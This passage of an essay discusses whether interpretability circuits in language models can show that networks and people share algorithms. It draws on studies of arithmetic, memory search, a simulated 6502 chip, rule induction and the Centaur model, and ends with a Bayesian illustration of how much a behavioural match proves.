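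The third premise requires circuits to belong at least partly to the algorithmic level, because otherwise comparing circuits would not be comparing algorithms. Ku and colleagues place circuits at the implementation level, but they accept that neural networks blur the two levels. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) holds that mechanistic interpretability targets the algorithmic level, as systems neuroscience does. A programmer can write down a program without mentioning transistors, but a trained network has no separate program. The same weights determine the steps and carry them out, so a good account of the network's circuit is partly an account of its algorithm.

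The fourth premise is the argument's weak point, even when both systems are networks. Researchers find a circuit using inputs they choose, and they have to check the network's behaviour to know whether that circuit also determines its answers on other inputs. Leela's look-ahead circuit favoured the winning move in thousands of puzzles where the network played a different move. Comparing a network with a person raises a more basic problem.

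### Only one side is open

Nobody has mapped the circuit a person uses to add 36 and 59, so researchers who compare Claude's two paths with human addition are comparing a circuit with a theory that psychologists inferred from response times, errors and self-reports. Any uncertainty in that theory carries over to the comparison. For example, psychologists still disagree about whether adults count or recall the answer when they add 3 and 2, so even a perfect account of a network's method could only show which of the two theories it resembles.

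Recordings from human neurons help a little. In 2017 Jan Kamiński and colleagues gave a version of Sternberg's memory task, with up to three pictures, to people with severe epilepsy whose doctors had placed electrodes in their brains. Some neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala stayed active while a patient remembered a particular picture, and their activity predicted how quickly and accurately the patient responded. Sternberg had no such evidence about intermediate states. But it shows how people keep the list in memory, while Sternberg wanted to know how they search it.

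In a 2022 study, Esther Kutter and colleagues recorded neurons in the medial temporal lobe while patients added and subtracted. The neurons' activity differed between addition and subtraction, whether the instruction was a word or a symbol. This is evidence that these neurons encode which operation to perform, but it doesn't show how patients perform it, including whether they carry digits.

Researchers already analyze networks and brains with similar methods. Keller and Eisenmann point out that a linear probe is essentially the same tool as multi-voxel pattern analysis, which neuroscientists use to read information from brain scans. Both tools may extract information that the system itself never uses. Researchers can check whether a network uses it by patching, but they can't copy the state of a person's neurons from one sum into another. Surgeons can disrupt a patient's arithmetic by stimulating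 part of the brain, but that is closer to a crude ablation than to patching.

### A chip with nothing hidden

Even complete recordings might not be enough. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the standard methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I, which engineers understand completely. In a simulation, they could record all 3,510 of the chip's transistors while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

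"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" reports the effects of breaking each transistor in a simulated chip, one at a time. For 1,565 transistors, this made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games from starting. Another 186 were each necessary for only one game. Each of these does something simple, such as helping to add two binary digits, that the other games happened not to need at that point, so it would be misleading to call one a Donkey Kong transistor.

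Other methods also found patterns that revealed little about how the chip works. The activity of some transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test of which regions influence which others found some real connections, but in Pitfall it missed the influence of the accumulator, where the chip keeps its results, on the other registers. Nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip reads an instruction, carries it out and moves on to the next.

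This makes it less likely that neuroscientists will find the human algorithm simply by recording more neurons. It is also a reason for caution about circuits in networks, because an attention head that seems essential for addition may be no more specific to addition than the "Donkey Kong transistors" were to Donkey Kong. Interpretability researchers are better placed than Jonas and Kording were, though. Jonas and Kording thought they would have learned more from breaking transistors if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. Researchers come close to this with a language model when they compare prompts that differ in only one respect.

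Jonas and Kording also say that if they had known the chip contained adders, they could have searched for them. A complexity profile can supply such a clue. The 6502 has no instruction for multiplying, so programmers must write a routine. A common one goes through the binary digits of one number and adds a shifted copy of the other number for each 1. Multiplying by 15, which is 1111 in binary, therefore takes longer than multiplying by 16, which is 10000. Someone with an accurate timer and no access to the chip could notice that the time depends on the number of 1s, guess the routine, and then know what to look for inside.

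### What a behavioural match can show

In January 2026, The Brown Daily Herald's *LLM reasoning has striking similarities with human cognition, Brown researchers find* presented a study as evidence that people and language models reason by similar mechanisms. The study, *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), compared the behaviour of people and models as they learned, but did not look inside the models.

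Loo and colleagues used an earlier experiment in which people learned the meaning of a made-up word, such as "wudsy", by guessing which shapes it described. It might mean "blue or small", or "the same shape as a yellow object". After each set of one to five shapes, people saw the right answers. The researchers tuned Gemma 7B, Google's open-weight model, on people's responses to some lists of shapes, then tested it on other lists, with the shapes described in text. The tuned model accounted for 84.8% of the variation in how often people called each object wudsy. Its accuracy often dropped at the same points as people's, apparently where a new example contradicted the best guess so far. A version tuned on the correct answers learned the rules better, but accounted for only 57.6% of the variation in people's responses.

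This is a much more detailed profile than a correlation between response times and token counts. The tuned model also fitted people better than the best existing theory, a Bayesian model that searches through logical formulas. When the researchers left 20 of the 112 rules out of the tuning, the model fitted people equally well on those rules, so it had not just learned a trick for each rule. But tuning hardly changed its responses to rules based on an idea missing from the others, such as having the majority colour.

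The match is harder to interpret because the tuning adjusted about 2% of Gemma's parameters, well over 100 million numbers, explicitly to reproduce human responses. The Brown Daily Herald quotes several Brown researchers who were not involved in the study. One of them, David Badre, thinks the results suggest "similar underlying computations". Another, Jake Russin, warns that language models learn to predict human language, so it is hard to tell shared principles from imitation.

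Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state its rule as it went along. Its stated rule agreed with 96.3% of its answers when "and", "or" and "not" were enough to express the correct rule. But its final rule was equivalent to the correct one only 44.1% of the time, compared with 82.4% for the Bayesian model. GPT-4 tended to string together descriptions of particular shapes. People may do the same, but earlier attempts to get them to state their rules failed. Loo and colleagues suggest that the best evidence about a model's logical operations may come from interpretability, and Gemma's public weights would allow such a study.

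A larger dispute concerns Centaur, a model that Marcel Binz and colleagues introduced in 2025. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions from 160 psychology experiments and proposed the result as a step towards a unified theory of the mind. *From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) cautions that a model can predict well without the right mechanism, and mentions critics who found that Centaur often departs from human behaviour in well-known experiments. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like performance.

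They concentrate on the two-step task. A player chooses one of two rockets. Rocket 1 goes to planet A 70% of the time and to planet B 30% of the time, and rocket 2 does the reverse. On the planet, the player chooses an alien that may have treasure. A player who knows these probabilities can work out the value of each rocket as

*Q*(rocket) = *P*(A) · *V*(A) + *P*(B) · *V*(B)

where *V* is the expected treasure on a planet. If *V*(A) is 0.2 and *V*(B) is 0.8, rocket 1 is worth 0.38 and rocket 2 is worth 0.62. Suppose the player takes rocket 1, lands on B by chance and finds treasure. Someone who simply repeats rewarded choices takes rocket 1 again, while someone who uses the formula switches to rocket 2. People's choices suggest a mixture of the two strategies.

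Da Pelo and colleagues gave five other language models information about the task without tuning them on human decisions, and some predicted people's choices almost as well as Centaur. This weakens the case that Centaur's fit reflects a special likeness to people. However, the test covered only 300 human decisions, and the researchers had to estimate each model's probabilities by asking it the same question 150 times. They also report that models not tuned on human decisions can closely match human brain scans.

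They then score how much of the presumed human mechanism Centaur has. It gets one sixth of the marks, for keeping information available between the choice and the reward. They give it nothing for updating its values after each reward, because its weights don't change during the task, and nothing for combining probabilities with values, because its design has no explicit step for this.

Those zeros are hard to justify without examining the model's internals. A model could hold an algorithm's values in its activations instead of its weights, and update them as the record of play gets longer. In 2024 Can Demircan and colleagues reported that Llama 3 70B, a close relative of the model behind Centaur, has features that match the difference between expected and actual reward, and that changing those features affected the model's estimates of value. A network's basic design doesn't rule out such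 a mechanism, though Da Pelo and colleagues are right that a behavioural match isn't enough to establish one.

### Using each to test the other

*On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (Shah, Warstadt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a four-stage procedure. Researchers adapt a human experiment for a model, state a "linking hypothesis" about which measure of the model corresponds to which measure of people, compare the results, and then repeat the comparison with other models or with parts of the model removed. One linking hypothesis pairs the length of a chain of thought with response time, and another pairs surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability a model gives a word, with reading time. A match under one hypothesis can disappear under another, so a match always depends on the linking hypothesis as well as the model. Shah and colleagues treat a behavioural match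 as the start of an investigation, and they think interpretability can help both to choose what to compare and to test what causes the match.

Researchers could also use circuits to design new experiments on people. Claude, for example, adds using two paths, one for a rough sum and one for the exact last digit. The sums 41 + 32 and 46 + 27 both come to 73, but only the second needs a carry. The carry adds a step for someone using the school method, but nothing in Claude's two paths makes the second sum harder. The two methods should also lead to different mistakes. Forgetting the carry would produce 63 only for 46 + 27, while a poor rough sum would produce 63 or 83 about equally often for both problems.

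Researchers could first check that Claude's own errors follow this pattern, then give people the same sums with a short deadline. If people often answered 63 for 46 + 27 but rarely for 41 + 32, that would be evidence against their using Claude's method. Psychologists already find that people are slower on sums with carries, which is also evidence against it. Researchers would have to analyse the results person by person, since some people may rely on estimates and others on the school method.

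Researchers can also predict difficulty from a model's training. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues reasoned that a model trained to predict text should do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text. According to Ku and colleagues, GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17% of the time when it was 29, a number that presumably appears less often in text. Counting 29 letters one at a time should be no harder than counting 30. GPT-4's weights are not public, so outsiders can't trace its circuit, but the profile is enough to show that it was not reliably counting in this way.

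Researchers can in turn use networks to test theories about people. People who briefly see several coloured shapes sometimes combine features of different objects, such as remembering a red circle after seeing a red square and a blue circle. One theory is that people process the objects together, and that objects with more features in common interfere more with each other. Ku and colleagues report that models that process both images and text make similar mistakes, at rates that depend on how much the features could interfere. Researchers could find how such a model represents each object's colour, then make those representations more distinct without changing the picture. If the mistakes became rarer, this would show that interference causes them in the model. The model would then be a working example of the theory, but only evidence from people could show that they make the mistakes for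 the same reason.

### Four possible results

Suppose researchers have a well-tested circuit for a task and the best available theory of how people do the task. The table shows what they could conclude from each combination of results.

| | The complexity profiles match | The complexity profiles differ |
|---|---|---|
| **The circuit's steps match the human theory** | Good evidence of a shared algorithm, if the theory has support beyond this profile | Possibly a shared algorithm whose steps have different costs |
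| **The circuit's steps differ from the human theory** | Either different algorithms that these problems can't separate, or a wrong theory of people | Good evidence of different algorithms, if both did the same task |

When a network matches people in both its steps and its complexity profile, the two matches may not be independent. If psychologists inferred the human theory from a curve, a network that follows the theory's steps is likely to produce that curve. The match is more informative if it extends to problems that weren't used to form the theory. The nearest existing case is probably the comparison between induction heads and human free recall, where the steps match for only one type of induction circuit.

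Memory search shows how people and a network could follow similar steps but have different complexity profiles. If people compare a test digit with the whole list at once, but with limited capacity, they do much the same as an attention head, except that longer lists slow them down. The two would then share an algorithm in outline, but not the functional architecture that strong equivalence requires.

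The argument for replacing profiles with circuits relies on the opposite case, in which different steps produce matching profiles. Qwen3-4B has trouble with similar lengths, such as 110 cm and 1.2 m, much as people do with similar numbers, but mainly because its cues about the numeral and the unit conflict. Researchers could test both on 110 cm and 120 cm, which differ by the same amount but don't create that conflict. People should still be slow if they find close numbers hard, but the model should have much less trouble. Researchers would use the circuit to choose the new problem and the resulting profile to tell the two procedures apart. If people had no trouble with this pair either, researchers would need to reconsider the theory about people.

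When both the steps and the complexity profiles differ, we can be fairly confident that the model and people use different methods, provided they did the same task. A model that reads a description of coloured shapes may not face the same problem as a person who sees them. The human average may also hide a group of people who use the model's method.

In practice, the steps will often match only partly. The language researchers Richard Futrell and Kyle Mahowald expect that investigators will have to accept "shades of gray" about which algorithm a model uses. They point out that investigators won't find neat algorithms in brains either.

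### How much agreement to expect

How much evidence a match provides also depends on how likely a shared algorithm seemed beforehand. Futrell and Mahowald argued that language models can teach linguists something, and in 2026 they replied to commentaries on their article. In one commentary, Philip Resnik imagined aliens who learn to produce language by reading every text ever written. He saw no reason to expect the mechanisms in their heads to correspond to ours. He pointed out that sharks and dolphins both catch prey, but sharks sense electric fields while dolphins use echoes.

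People who expect a correspondence often appeal to the contravariance principle, which says that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so systems that succeed at them should be more alike. Resnik doubts that this applies to language, which he thinks is hard partly because it consists of very different subproblems. If he is right, the difficulty of the whole task may do little to limit the solutions to each part. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, reply that people seem to process sound, grammar and meaning in a much more unified way than Resnik's view suggests. They add that dolphin scientists would learn a great deal from sharks whose brains were easy to examine, even where the mechanisms differed.

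That last point is a good reason to study language models, but it doesn't make a shared mechanism more likely. To see roughly how much the disagreement matters, suppose an optimist gives a shared algorithm a 50% chance before seeing any results, and a sceptic gives it 10%. They agree that two systems with the same algorithm would have matching profiles 90% of the time. If the test is only whether harder problems take longer, different algorithms might match 60% of the time. A match then raises the optimist's estimate to 60% and the sceptic's to 14%. If researchers instead choose problems on which different algorithms would match only 5% of the time, a match raises the estimates to 95% and 67%.
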